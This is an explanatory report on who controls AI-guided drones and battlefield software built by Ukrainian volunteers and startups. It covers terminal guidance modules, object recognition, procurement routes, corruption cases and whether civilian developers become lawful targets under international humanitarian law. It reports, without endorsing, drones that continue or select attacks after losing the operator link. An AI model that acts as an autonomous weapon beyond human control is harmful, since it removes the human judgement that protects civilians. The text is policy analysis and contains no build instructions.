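# Who controls military AI built by volunteers and startups in a crisis

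## How civilians came to build combat software and AI-guided drones

Since Russia seized Crimea and war began in the Donbas in 2014, civilians have built much of the software and many of the drones that Ukraine fights with. They have done so on a far larger scale since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Some are volunteers, who supply military technology unpaid or through a charity. Others run startups that sell or give their products to the army. Volunteers and startups have made battle maps, programs that detect vehicles in drone video, and guidance units that steer a drone through the last stretch of an attack after the pilot gives up control. An army normally settles within its own ranks who may order a strike and who may alter or withdraw a weapon, but in Ukraine the answers now involve civilians.

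Nazar Bigun, a physicist who co-founded the company NORDA Dynamics, was leading a software team at a German startup when the full-scale invasion began. According to *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025), he founded a volunteer group in early 2023 that came to make 200 first-person-view (FPV) drones a month. These are small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a target. Pilots told the group that fewer and fewer attacks succeeded, and Bigun began writing code that could finish an attack without them. NORDA sells a small module, Underdog, that manufacturers attach to their drones; it makes no drones itself. The newspaper dates the company to 2024, while ITKeyMedia, a technology news site, says it was formed in early 2023 and immediately began testing with volunteer drone units. Perhaps the volunteer project and the firm were never clearly separate.

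Drone makers had bought more than 15,000 units of NORDA's targeting software by late 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The company later told the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, for *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, that dozens of Ukrainian manufacturers had integrated the module. By the end of 2025, NORDA had provided frontline units with more than 50,000 modules.

A crew then flies the drone on orders. The New York Times described one such flight with a different AI-guided drone, the Bumblebee, from a venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Russian jammers had twice stopped ordinary drones from reaching a warehouse in an occupied border village. A pilot with the call sign Lipa, of the National Guard's 13th Khartia Brigade, was assigned the third attempt. He and his navigator compared the camera image with a digital map, agreed on the building, and flipped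 the switch that gave the software control of the drone. By the newspaper's account, the assignment itself served as approval from above, and the two men made the final identification.

### What the AI does

Object recognition is the use of AI to find and name things in video. People label many frames by hand (tank, lorry, infantryman), and a neural network adjusts itself until its labels match theirs. It can then label similar shapes in new footage. Avengers, Ukraine's best-known object recognition system, began with a team of volunteers in 2022. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that they labelled footage from fixed cameras along main roads to follow Russian columns. When the Russians retreated from the north, the road cameras became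 much less useful, and the team had to start again with drone video, in which angles, distances and image quality vary far more. Avengers now belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

Automated detection is attractive because drones and other unmanned systems along the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* The ministry says that Avengers detects about 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds to detect a single item. These figures date from 2025 and don't include the number of false alarms, which could endanger civilians in vans that resemble military ones.

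AI terminal guidance is software on a drone that tracks a chosen target and steers the last stretch of the attack without a pilot. Before that, the pilot manually takes off, flies to the area and finds a target. With NORDA's module, the pilot then places a cursor over the target, looks at it in a magnified window and approves the attack, a step called pixel lock. The software then follows the target from one camera image to the next and corrects the drone's course towards it.

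After lock-on, an operator can still take back control of a drone, but only while the radio link holds. In a demonstration that The New York Times watched, NORDA's test pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car, lifted his hands from the controller, and took control back just before the drone reached the windscreen. He did this twice in quick succession. Lipa's Bumblebee lost its connection during the dive and carried on into the wall. If a civilian had walked out of the warehouse at that moment, Lipa could have done nothing. Armies buy terminal guidance for the moments when the link fails, which is also when the operator can't override it.

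Some drones may leave the crew with less than that. The Hornet, also from Schmidt's company, matches its camera image against reference pictures of equipment, ranks what it finds and presents a choice for the operator to confirm. But if it loses contact with its base, it selects and attacks a target without the operator, according to The Insider's *General AI*, an overview from the summer of 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Smart weapons* that a human operator makes the final decision on both the target and the attack. The two accounts conflict unless the ministry counts the launch as that decision. The claim about the Hornet comes from a single report, though The New York Times also found that some weapons in Ukraine can identify targets at the end of a flight with no human involved.

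The remaining, less visible use of AI is to process information for commanders. A battle management system gathers reports and video on a shared map so that commanders can choose targets and assign units. Ukraine's main one is Delta, which volunteers began and the ministry later took over. AI helps when there is too much to read. Many soldiers still report sightings in ordinary chat groups, some of which carry thousands of messages a day in no fixed format. A privately built system called Griselda extracts places, names and equipment from these messages and from intercepted Russian calls, then puts the results on Delta's map. Its founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, who has a commercial interest in the system, told CSIS that it cuts human labour by an estimated 99%. UNITED24 Media reported in *How Ukraine's New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces* that the ministry's AI centre has been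 testing SPECTR, a program that analyses battlefield data, automates headquarters tasks and predicts Russian manoeuvres. An error in such a system can put a marker in the wrong place on a map, and a drone crew may then fly to it.

### Why the army turned to civilians

Ukraine entered the war with closed, state-run defence research. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* contrasts this with the country's later reliance on private companies and civilian engineers. Procurement was slow and opaque, and one state enterprise, UkrOboronProm, dominated it. Military Times' *What the Pentagon might learn from Ukraine about fielding new tech* (2025) reports that experts were predicting the enterprise's collapse as late as 2021.

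After 2014, Ukrainian programmers began building military software without waiting for the state. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, written in late 2024, counts 11 mapping and battle management systems that civilians developed and brought to the army between 2014 and 2022. None of these systems used AI yet. They were unofficial, but their makers talked directly to the soldiers who used them, and some spread to nearly every unit that had a use for them. Official projects with the same purpose usually failed. Drones mattered much less in those years. Soldiers mostly bought them with their own money, often Chinese models meant for farms or wedding photography, and volunteer organisations did not make them a priority before 2022.

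The full-scale invasion changed both the scale and the aim of the effort. Ukraine had many skilled people to draw on; a study for its digital ministry counted 243 AI companies and more than 307,000 IT specialists. Parts were cheap, and a small team could combine a hobby computer, a camera, a free autopilot program and a published vision model into something worth testing at the front.

These teams were trying to solve the problem of jamming. An ordinary FPV drone needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. A jammer floods those frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the picture or the controls and the drone crashes. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who in 2024 put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30–50% and falling. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline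 drones*, a pilot of the 58th brigade said that without the guidance software he would never have reached what appeared to be a tank some 20 kilometres away.

Speed probably best explains why the army did not build all this itself. Ukrainian defence industry executives told CSIS that Russian forces once took a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian device, but might now need two or three days. The official process for bringing in a new weapon took more than two years. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence set up an accelerator meant to shorten it to about 45 days. The government also raised the profit it allowed drone makers from 1% to 25% and founded Brave1, a state body that funds, tests and lists defence technology from private makers. The digital ministry, which is responsible for AI policy, said it would not propose any regulation of AI in defence.

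The state took part alongside civilians. *Learning from Ukraine's Adaptive Governance in the Defence Sector* (2026) describes how state, army, industry and society together shaped the country's capacity to adapt after 2014. Government also helped fund the work. NORDA, for example, drew on government funds as well as venture capital.

### The scale in 2026

More than 200 Ukrainian companies now produce AI-enabled drones, and the armed forces use more than 70 different systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Brave1's online marketplace offers military units 46 AI products, including target recognition and terminal guidance modules. LB.ua published these figures in August 2026 in *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems*. The ministry wants every drone at the front to carry such technology.

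These figures count firms and products, not AI-guided drones in use. In 2024 the army began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, equal to half of one per cent of the roughly two million drones Ukraine built that year. The New York Times reported that at the end of 2025 drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. The AI-guided share has certainly risen since. The ministry said in September 2026 that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but the announcement as reported in InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026) gave no starting number.

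### Four kinds of control

To ask who controls such a weapon is to ask about several different powers.

Command authority is the power to order, approve or stop the use of a system. It runs down the ranks from a headquarters to the pilot who decides whether to lock on. Technical control is the power to change, update, limit or switch off a system, and it belongs to whoever has the code, servers, keys or data. Legal authority is the power to admit a system to service or ban it. In Ukraine the state holds this power and exercises it partly through codification, which gives a product a supply code and admits it to regular military supply. Financial control is the power to fund or buy a product, or to stop doing so. Ministries, charities and investors have this power, and so do fighting units, which can exchange electronic points for drones on an internal marketplace.

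At least four parties share these powers over an FPV drone with NORDA's module. The brigade and its pilot have command authority. NORDA has technical control of the guidance code, and its successive updates have extended the range of lock-on from 400 metres to 2,000 and enabled the drone to chase moving vehicles. The Ministry of Defence decides whether the module enters regular supply. The Ukrainian state and private investors provide the money. Varangians, a Swedish firm, led the $1 million round that TechUkraine reported in *Ukraine's NORDA Dynamics Lands $1M to Scale War-Tested AI Drone Technology* (2025), and Ukrainian funds and a US-based fund also took part.

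Each of these parties has a power the others lack. A brigade commander can ground the drone immediately but cannot change what its software can follow. NORDA can change that in the next version but cannot order or forbid a flight. The ministry can keep the module out of official supply. The investors can refuse to fund the next version but cannot control the thousands of modules already at the front.

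Makers keep some technical control long after delivery. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes how manufacturers print QR codes on their drones, which soldiers scan to reach the maker's support team. Firms also encrypt the onboard software so that Russian engineers cannot copy it from a captured drone, and this presumably also prevents a brigade's own technicians from accessing it.

The state also has some control through the data it holds. The ministry's Avengers Labs platform contains five million labelled frames of combat footage. Ukrainian companies and up to 12 British ones may train their models on the footage, but it stays inside the ministry's system, as Mukhina reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026). A firm that wants to retrain its model on newer footage from that collection has to ask the ministry for access again.

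### The law that applies to all of them

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armies may fight and protects people who do not fight. Its main treaties are the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols, and The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* notes that states drafted them long before autonomous weapons existed. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target combatants, broadly the members of the armed forces, but may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The only objects they may target are military objectives, meaning those that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm to civilians that the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires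 attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. A pilot whose link has failed after lock-on cannot call off the attack, so with AI terminal guidance much of the legal judgement has to be complete before the pilot approves it.

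## What mapping studies and interviews show about who builds, pays and buys

The pilot who approves an attack uses a drone that other people built, paid for and chose. In *Civil Society as Arms Producer*, Zarembo and Csernatoni (2025) assembled a database of Ukrainian drone makers to find out who these people were in 2022 and 2023. They also wanted to know why civilians had taken on work that states usually reserve for a defence industry.

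### A database of 38 drone makers

Zarembo and Csernatoni collected their data in January and February 2024. They searched Google by keyword and found the names of makers and models, as well as the news outlets that followed military technology most closely. They then looked up each name in the press and on makers' websites, recording whether the maker was a business or a civil society organisation and what kind of drone it built (strike, reconnaissance, FPV or cargo). They dropped models with too little reliable information, such as those with a name and a type but no known maker. That left 38 makers, 31 of them companies and 7 clearly non-profit.

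They coded the list in Visone, a program for social network analysis, which is the study of ties between people or organisations, and produced a diagram of companies, civil society organisations and drone types. The diagram includes none of the usual measures, such as how many ties each maker has, so it can't show which makers the others depended on.

Companies and charities were hard to tell apart. Dronarnia, a workshop that builds FPV and reconnaissance drones, is a charity fund, but it set up a company called Drone Space to sell its products legally. Another charity, Khvylia 91, has a similar arrangement. Some companies behaved like charities. The head of UA Dynamics said his firm sold its Punisher strike drone to the army at cost, for $50,000, although foreign customers had offered $200,000. The founder of TAF Drones said the firm gave its drones away until August 2023, and now spends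 40% of revenue on research and donates the rest. He presumably meant profit, since the firm also has to buy parts.

These are owners' statements to journalists, and Zarembo and Csernatoni had no financial accounts to check them against. The period of selling at cost seems to have been short, judging by figures for the wider industry. *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that the industry lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022 and made a net profit of more than 13.8 billion (roughly $330 million) in 2024.

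Many builders had no organisation backing them. Zarembo and Csernatoni describe a volunteer team in Ivano-Frankivsk that could assemble 15 FPV drones a day, and one in Ternopil, led by a 15-year-old pupil, that reportedly made 30 a month. Such teams followed a ready-made plan and used imported parts. The state accommodated makers of every size. The army had approved only seven drone models when the full-scale invasion began, and 62 by 2023.

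The database can't show what share of all makers were non-profit. Seven of its 38 makers (18%) were, but Zarembo and Csernatoni cite estimates of more than 200 official manufacturers and hundreds of unlicensed workshops. Their search could find only makers that accepted some publicity. They also removed the full list from the published article for security reasons, so other researchers can't check how they classified a particular firm. They didn't record how many drones each maker delivered or who could alter the software. The number of firms also depends on the definition. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, counts at least 150 companies in the drone sector in 2025, while Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Lieutenant General Ivan Havryliuk* that a deputy defence minister spoke of more than 500 makers of unmanned systems.

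Zarembo and Csernatoni ask whether this mixture of state and civilian production erodes or strengthens democratic control over the means of force, but they don't settle the question. They argue that crowdfunding gives ordinary people some influence over what the army fights with, which could strengthen that control. They also warn that volunteers help make militarisation and the automation of killing seem normal.

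Their best example of mixed funding is Eskadron, which had 15% of Ukraine's FPV market in 2023. Its first buyer was an Odesa charity. A large order from Serhii Sternenko, a blogger who raises money for drones, then let it quadruple production. A later order came from the state communications service, which paid with money that a Telegram channel had raised through United24, the government's fundraising platform. Crowdfunding lets more people take part in buying weapons without changing who controls their use. Eskadron would have built fewer drones without donors, but they had no say in where a brigade flew them. Donors also don't answer to parliament for what they choose to fund.

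### Who picks, who pays and who can refuse

CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* describes the official buying routes as of mid-2025. CSIS interviewed people from the armed forces, the Ministry of Defence and the Defence Procurement Agency, which buys weapons for the ministry. The report doesn't give the number of interviewees, and its account of recent reforms comes largely from the officials who carried them out.

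In the oldest route, each unit estimates its needs for the coming year. The General Staff combines these estimates into one request, which the ministry fits to the budget, often changing the items or quantities. The agency then holds tenders and signs contracts, and the drones reach the units through army warehouses. A brigade may wait months and receive something other than what it asked for.

Framework agreements loosen this slightly. The army tells the agency what range, payload or endurance it needs, without naming a model. The agency approves a pool of makers whose products meet these requirements and holds tenders among them. It holds the tenders for FPV drones in a closed part of the state's electronic procurement system, where the makers' names stay hidden.

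Nearly 700 military units can also buy directly from makers without central approval. CSIS reports that in December 2024 the government allowed money for drones to go directly from the state budget to units, and allocated $650 million for the next 11 months. Local authorities can add their own money.

In July 2025 the agency launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where units choose what to order under central contracts. The agency signs an open contract that caps how much a maker may supply, then lists the maker's products. A brigade picks from the list, the agency confirms the order, and the maker delivers straight to the brigade. The agency pays only after the brigade signs for the goods. The pilot covered 12 brigades and 1 billion hryvnias (about $24 million) of FPV drones.

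Charities work outside all four routes. The table compares the four routes and charities. Its last column, on refusal, is an inference from the steps above, because CSIS does not treat refusal as a separate power.

| Route | Who picks the product | Who pays | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central order | General Staff and ministry, starting from units' requests | State budget | The ministry, by changing the request |
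| Framework agreement | The agency, by tender | State budget | The agency, by keeping a maker out of the pool |
| Unit's own purchase | The unit | State or local budget | The unit's commander; the state, by withholding approval of the model |
| DOT-Chain Defence | The unit, from the agency's list | State budget | The agency, by not listing a maker; the unit, by not signing for the goods |
| Charity | The fund | Donors | The fund; the unit, by leaving the drones unused |

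Charities now supply a smaller share of Ukraine's drones than they once did. By mid-June 2023 the government's Army of Drones project had supplied 12,531 drones and a single charity, the Prytula Foundation, had supplied 8,498, according to Zarembo and Csernatoni. In 2025 the agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones directly, and another 200,000 drones went through DOT-Chain, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies team up with top volunteer* that Sternenko's fund, one of the largest, had bought 299,365 drones in total by November 2026. That is about an eighth of what the agency delivered directly in 2025.

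But national totals can hide large gaps at the front. The 13th Khartia Brigade, whose pilot flew the Bumblebee into the warehouse, told LB.ua (2025) that it mainly used drones from the state. A few months later, the brigade's head of unmanned systems estimated in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that direct state supply met at most a third of the demand for fibre-optic drones. Jammers can't stop these drones because the pilot's commands travel down a cable. This is one officer's estimate for one type of drone, but it was the type that units most needed against jamming.

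Control over money can also shift quickly. In 2023, cities could return 10% to 100% of the income tax they collected to the military units registered there, and brigades spent it on drones. *Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 study by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, describes how drone makers grew on these orders. Around the start of 2024, the government redirected the tax to the central budget, and the brigades lost the money.

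### Workshops near the front

Front-line workshops often modify drones again after delivery. Ukrainian soldiers told the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor that every FPV drone their units received went through one. The newsletter does not say how many soldiers it interviewed, so this may not be true of the whole army. Technicians there arm the drones and tune them to local conditions. They can print parts such as mounts and release mechanisms for explosives, and can convert most standard FPV drones to fibre-optic control.

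This gives brigades some technical control of their own. A technician who fits a different warhead or radio changes what the drone can do after the state has already approved the model. Most workshops probably can't yet modify the encrypted code of a guidance module, but that may change. Ukraine's Arms Monitor mentions a hobbyist with no technical education who, with the help of AI tools, took two weeks to build an AI model that recognised targets in FPV video, though nobody used it in combat.

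Some brigades build drones from scratch. KSE Institute estimated Ukraine's defence technology market at $6.8 billion in 2025 and called this conservative, partly because the statistics leave out what brigades make themselves, since it is never sold. Purchases by charities and units are also hard to count.

The workshops also matter to makers, because soldiers there find the faults. CSIS found that under the old central route, reports of faults almost never reached the maker. Where a unit buys for itself, its soldiers can call the engineers directly, but these contacts depend on personal acquaintance. A brigade tends to stay with makers it knows and may never hear of a better product. Snake Island Institute saw a benefit in these close ties, because informal technical standards developed as makers met the demands of the most advanced units.

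The ministry wanted to make this line available to every soldier through Army+, its app for military personnel. A soldier would enter a drone's serial number, choose a fault from a short list and send the report to the maker. This was still a plan when CSIS described it, but the ministry was already using the app for surveys. By late July 2025 it had run 18 and received more than 370,000 responses, an average of about 20,000 per survey and far more than any researcher has reached. The answers led to a drone course and better secure chat in Delta. But the ministry chose the questions, and those that CSIS reports are about training and software features, so we can't learn from them whether soldiers trust the makers' updates or feel able to refuse a drone.

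### What the state can give and withhold

The Ukrainian state owns few of the companies that make its drones, but it can help or hinder them. Brave1 had given out 135 grants worth $2.3 million by the end of 2023, according to the Snake Island Institute. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's defense tech market reaches $6.8B in 2025* reports that Brave1 gave more than $60 million to over 600 companies in 2025. Another 108 firms shared $160 million in cheap loans.

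The state has far more influence through its orders. It can pay up to 70% of a drone contract in advance, which a young firm may need to buy parts at all. In return, the maker must have a state forensic institute assess its costs and must keep within the 25% cap on profit. By October 2026 the agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to ministry figures in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). But the state has this influence only while it has money for orders. In September 2026 President Zelensky linked much of a $27 billion budget deficit to defence spending, including drones, and warned of serious difficulties that winter (*Zelensky warns Ukraine could face 'serious challenges' with drones this winter*, Denisova, 2026).

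The approval process will still give the state leverage over makers after the war. Makers can now get a wartime permit for a new system, often within two weeks for drones, instead of going through the full procedure for adopting a weapon. These permits are valid only during the war, and officials told CSIS that they expect every system to go through the full procedure afterwards. A maker with thousands of drones at the front could then have no product it is allowed to sell to the army.

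Exemption from mobilisation may be the most personal of these levers. Ukraine can exempt employees of firms that it classes as critical, and a small company that loses two or three engineers to the army may lose its product too. In *Corruption in procurement of UAVs and electronic warfare systems*, Ukraine's National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) alleges that the owner and director of a drone maker helped to arrange fictitious jobs for at least 15 men liable for the draft, at $5,000 to $12,000 each. No court had ruled on this when the bureau published its findings. The case suggests that people will pay a great deal for a job that exempts them, but it doesn't show that officials have used exemptions to put pressure on a maker.

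Makers have some power to resist the state. The state controls exports, and in an April 2026 survey of 42 defence companies by their association, Technological Forces of Ukraine, 64% wanted simpler export procedures, according to Odessa Journal. In UNITED24 Media's *Tech Force Ukraine 2026 will define the future of Ukraine's drone industry*, the same association warned that without steady orders and clear export rules, companies might continue to move production to Poland, Lithuania or the Czech Republic. Software firms can probably leave most easily. They also depend less on the state for money. Ukrainian defence technology companies attracted about $129 million in investment in 2025, and KSE Institute found that the largest investments went into AI and software.

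China has leverage over nearly all of these manufacturers because it can refuse to license exports of parts such as motors, and grants or orders from Kyiv can't replace those parts. In 2025, Snake Island Institute and the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, a makers' association, polled 30 manufacturers and held 13 hour-long interviews. Of the 30 firms, 29 imported parts from China, 12 had suffered delays, and 23 said they planned to phase out Chinese parts. The sample is small and came through the association, so the exact proportions mean little, but that is unlikely to explain a result of 29 out of 30.

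### A fundraiser inside the ministry

Sternenko, whose order had helped Eskadron grow, became an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Defence announced in *Serhii Sternenko appointed adviser on enhancing the use of UAVs* that he would work on the performance of drone units, because 50 of about 400 units accounted for some 70% of confirmed hits. As an adviser, he had no power to command a unit or sign a contract.

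He still had influence. Euromaidan Press' *Our state became further from victory* reports that when he lost the post in July, after Fedorov's dismissal, he said he had helped to standardise ground control stations for fibre-optic drones and that new tender requirements for FPV drones were nearly complete. His position was awkward because his fund buys FPV drones in bulk, and he was helping to decide what the state would require of the firms that sell them. He may well have known more about those firms than anyone in the ministry, and nothing suggests that he gained from the role, but an official buyer with private ties to suppliers would normally have to declare them.

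Sternenko has since offered to help the new minister, Yevhenii Khmara. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian top volunteer from outgoing minister’s own team* describes Sternenko as a former adviser, so he no longer steers a state programme from within, but he is still linked to the state through his fund. Mukhina reports that in November 2026 the fund signed an agreement with Ukraine's two main anti-corruption agencies to continue exchanging information about defence procurement. Zarembo and Csernatoni note that scholars long saw civil society as a watchdog over the security sector, a role Sternenko's fund now combines with making large purchases of its own.

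Fedorov, by contrast, moved from government to the private sector. Two months after his dismissal as defense minister, he announced a private "Army of Robots" initiative that would combine investment, production and research, according to Farrell (2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

### Should the units or the centre choose?

Speed is the main argument for letting units buy, since Russian jamming can change long before a central order arrives. Units also know what they need. A drone that works over open fields, for example, may be useless in a forest or a town. OSW adds that many small workshops are harder for Russia to destroy than a few large factories. It also reports that the state tightened control in December 2024, when it began requiring suppliers to get certificates and expert assessments before selling to the army. The rules were meant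 to raise quality, but they slowed urgent purchases and gave officials a new document they could demand bribes for.

One argument for central control is compatibility. The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, fly more than 250 models. Many systems on the state-backed marketplace don't connect to Delta, so their footage may never reach the common map. Scattered orders also keep makers small, because firms can't plan production lines around purchases they can't foresee. And units don't always choose well. Havryliuk, the deputy minister, said only some of the available drones were effective enough, according to Odessa Journal.

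Investigators allege corruption in drone purchases by both military units and central bodies, although people often cite corruption as a reason to centralise. In the criminal case with the fictitious jobs, NABU also alleges that a National Guard unit paid nearly 10 million hryvnias for FPV drones, including more than 3 million in overpayment that went back to the organisers. In *UAH 254M drone procurement scheme*, NABU says that officials of the state communications service, a central body, contracted in September 2023 for 3,400 Chinese drones at 60–90% above market prices. Ukraine's Accounting Chamber, the state's external auditor, found that more than half of state contracts for Ukrainian-made unmanned systems in 2024 and the first half of 2025 broke procurement law, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Problems with drone procurement*. Other government audits, which cover all weapons, identified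 18 companies that won new contracts after defaulting on earlier ones; six of them had never fulfilled a contract, according to hromadske's *Secret audits show Ukraine lost $1.2 billion to fraud, waste*.

This evidence does not show whether central buying or buying by units loses the larger share of its money, because the auditors reviewed many central contracts, while the evidence on units comes from one criminal case. Central buying has at least left records that auditors can read.

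Splitting the choice between the state and the unit seems better than leaving it entirely to either. The state decides which products are safe, compatible and fairly priced, and the unit chooses among them. DOT-Chain does roughly this, and the ministry planned to put 70% of its 2026 drone purchases through it. Its weak point is the limited list of makers. OSW counted only a dozen or so in the early months, and a brigade that depended on the platform could not get a good drone from a firm outside the list.

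The ministry has tried to reduce officials' discretion over such choices. According to NACP, Ukraine's corruption-prevention agency, Fedorov signed an order basing drone requirements on battlefield data and proven results, instead of letting officials name a product, as they sometimes had. Whoever records and verifies those results will influence what the army buys.

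## Legal analysis of whether the people who build it may be attacked

The people who design, build and repair Ukraine's drones are mostly civilians, and whether Russia may lawfully attack them depends on what each person does and when. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

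The treaty does not define "a direct part". Between 2003 and 2008, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, to try to define it. *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025) recounts that the ICRC wanted a text everyone could accept and gave up when the experts failed to agree. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) therefore gives only its own view and binds no state. The guidance still has influence, and *Will the centre hold?* (Mačák, 2023) lists Colombia, Denmark, France and Germany among the states that have endorsed its tests, though France and Germany did so specifically for cyber operations. The United States uses a looser standard of its own.

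These arguments cover how commanders should apply the rule, and are not evidence of whom Russian commanders choose to attack or whether they consult the rule at all.

### The three tests

On the ICRC's reading, a civilian takes a direct part only through a specific act that passes three tests together.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure legally protected people or destroy protected objects. The harm need not actually happen, and the act need not be violent. Clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's communications is enough.

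An act meets the direct causation test if it causes the harm in a single step or is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does. The ICRC added the second possibility because modern attacks divide the work among several people. In its example of a drone strike, one specialist flies the aircraft, another person marks the target, a radio operator passes on orders and a commander oversees them all. Few of them would cause any harm alone, but all of them take a direct part in hostilities. Physical distance doesn't matter, so a drone pilot can meet the test from far away, while a cook doesn't meet it by feeding soldiers at the front.

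To have a belligerent nexus, an act must be designed to help one side by harming the other. Stealing army equipment for private use fails this test because the thief weakens the army but not on its enemy's behalf. The test depends on the act's purpose, not the person's motives, so it makes no difference whether a programmer works for money or out of patriotism. Someone completely unaware of his role, such as a driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in his vehicle, keeps his protection from attack.

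If a commander is in doubt after taking feasible steps to check, he must presume that the civilian is protected.

### Why building a weapon is usually indirect

The ICRC classes designing, producing and transporting weapons as indirect participation in hostilities, because this work builds the capacity to do harm but does not itself inflict it. It applies this even to a workshop that assembles and stores improvised bombs. That work may be linked to the explosion by an unbroken chain of events, but someone else still has to plant and detonate the bomb. Hathaway and colleagues note that the experts were divided on this example.

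Doing indispensable work does not by itself make a civilian a direct participant in hostilities. If it did, munitions workers and farmers would lose their protection from attack, because no army can fight without ammunition or food. A person can also take a direct part without being indispensable, as one of several lookouts at an ambush does even if the ambush would have succeeded without him.

Design, production or transport does count as direct participation in hostilities when it is an integral part of a specific military operation. People who load bombs onto an aircraft for an attack participate directly, even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the target is chosen in flight. Moving the same bombs from a factory to a storehouse for future use is not direct participation. This line is harder to draw for software than for bombs, because a single update can serve both tomorrow's attack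 and later ones.

Some lawyers think the ICRC protects too many people. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, would ask how critical an act is to the use of violence against the enemy. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), he applied this idea to the Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel targeted in Operation Rising Lion, and argued that such scientists may pass the causation test because some weapons matter far more than others. Hathaway and colleagues find a similar idea in the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. The manual does not treat workers in munitions factories far from the fighting as lawful targets, but it cites the view that scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project were.

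Nils Melzer, who edited the ICRC guidance, objects that attackers could stretch a test based on a person's importance to suit themselves. His objection seems especially strong for drone software. A small Ukrainian firm may depend on two or three engineers, so an enemy applying the test would count nearly every founder as critical.

### Four people who work on drone software

The 2009 guidance predates AI terminal guidance, so the first three results below are applications of its tests by analogy.

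A programmer working at home on general guidance code might extend the distance at which a module can lock on to a vehicle. Her code is meant to harm Russian forces and probably will. But her work fails the causation test, because a manufacturer still has to install the module, a brigade has to receive the drone, and a pilot has to choose a target. On the ICRC's reading, Russia may not target her at any time. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result for people who produce and sell cyber tools, whom it compares with arms workers. Under the broader readings, she probably keeps her protection if she is one of many programmers, but the chief designer of a module that half the army relies on might not. Hathaway and colleagues also consider a programmer who writes malware to disrupt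 enemy military communications. The broadest reading would make him a target for months, from the first plans to the support he gives after release.

An engineer who retrains a model for a particular attack probably takes a direct part in hostilities, even from an office hundreds of kilometres away. Suppose a brigade plans to attack a camouflaged air-defence launcher at a known site and asks a company to retrain its recognition model overnight on fresh images of the launcher. This work resembles loading the bombs, because it prepares that specific attack. If the same engineer adds the same images to the next general release, for any brigade to install, the work is indirect.

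Many real updates probably fall between these two. Russian forces can adapt to a new device within days, so a firm may rush out a fix knowing crews will use it that week but not where. The ICRC says preparing a general campaign of unspecified operations is not direct participation, which favours the engineer. Under the broader readings, the rushed fix would more readily count as direct participation.

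Whether a company employee takes a direct part in hostilities by keeping a targeting service running during an attack depends on how closely the help is tied to that attack. A technician who restores a video feed so that a crew can finish its strike does much the same job as the radio operator in the ICRC's example, and takes a direct part. An engineer who keeps a service online for thousands of users, a few of whom happen to be attacking something, is closer to a worker at a power station that supplies the army, whose participation the ICRC treats as indirect. A call to a drone maker's support team could begin as general help, such as explaining how to install an update, and become assistance with a specific operation if the employee then talks a crew through a fault just before a planned attack.

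Defending the service against hackers raises the same problem. Greipl and colleagues warn that protecting military networks from cyber operations could amount to direct participation in hostilities. In Mačák's view, a company that strikes back at the source of an intrusion may be participating directly, but one that only restores its system afterwards is not.

Courts have also disagreed about technical support. Israel's Supreme Court, in a case about targeted killings, counted a person who services the weapons of unlawful combatants as a direct participant, however far he is from the battlefield. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not count someone who gives specialist advice on maintaining weapons.

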